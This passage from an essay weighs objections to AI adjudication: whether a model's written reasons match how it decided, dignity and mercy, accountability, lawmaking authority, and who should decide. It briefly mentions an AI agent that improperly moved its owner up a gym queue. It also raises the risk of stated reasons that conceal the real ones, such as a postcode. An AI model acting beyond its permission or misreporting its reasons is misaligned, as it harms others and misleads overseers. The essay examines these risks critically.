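Giving the real reasons for a decision is harder. If a model can argue convincingly for either result, its written reasons may have little to do with how it reached the one it chose. Judges have a similar problem. Those who awarded the injured electrician less after seeing an irrelevant $75,000 figure would probably not have listed it among their reasons. But software's reasons can be tested with the same paired files that can reveal bias, whereas a judge given the second file would remember the first. If a tool refuses a tenant more time and cites his arrears, but grants it when only his postcode is changed, the arrears were not the whole reason.

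### Which objections would remain?

Some people think a judge must feel something for the person in court. Vos argues that machines cannot really show mercy, however well they imitate it. Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* that Peter Quinlan, an Australian chief justice, suggested that machines' lack of conscious experience could make law "inhuman". This objection applies even when a machine and a merciful judge would impose the same sentence, so better decisions would not answer it.

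Chen and colleagues describe two versions of the argument from dignity. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that courts differ from other ways of settling disputes because the people affected can take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. A machine might meet that standard if it changed its decisions in response to good arguments, and only good ones. Jeremy Waldron adds that the law should respect people as having their own views about how a rule applies to them. If that respect requires someone who understands those views, a machine without understanding cannot provide it.

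Human courts often fall short of this ideal too. Many decide cases on paper or in a few minutes, and a person who waits two years for a hearing may not feel respected. The objection is therefore strongest where the alternative is a careful judge with time to listen, and where the state is taking away someone's liberty or children.

Accountability also remains a problem. A judge signs her rulings and can lose her position for misconduct. A legislature could make a minister or chief judge answer for an automatic system and require compensation for its mistakes. That official would be responsible for the system's overall performance, but no person would have decided to send a particular defendant to prison.

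The growth of law raises a question of authority. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) lists three kinds of case that existing information cannot settle:

- new situations that the law did not anticipate;
- standards too imprecise to show which side of the line a case falls on;
- choices between considerations that have no common measure.

A small example of the first kind is the AI agent Vos mentions, which improperly moved its owner up the queue for gym classes. When the law leaves open who is liable, a court that decides the question helps to make the law. A good model could write a sensible ruling, but that would not give it the authority to make law.

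A court could send such cases to judges and automate the rest. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026) describes a similar proposal to identify the parts of court work where capable models would not violate due process. But somebody has to recognise which cases are new. If software does the sorting, it can prevent the law from changing by treating an unusual claim as routine. Judges could limit this by regularly reading a random sample of the cases the software classified as routine.

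Lord Briggs, a UK Supreme Court judge, calls the role of AI in courts a democratic question for the people, "and for taxpayers in particular", and not for lawyers and judges to settle (Briggs, 2026). Judges have an interest in keeping their jobs, but taxpayers have an interest too, because all of them would save money from automatic decisions, while the mistakes would fall on the few who end up in court.
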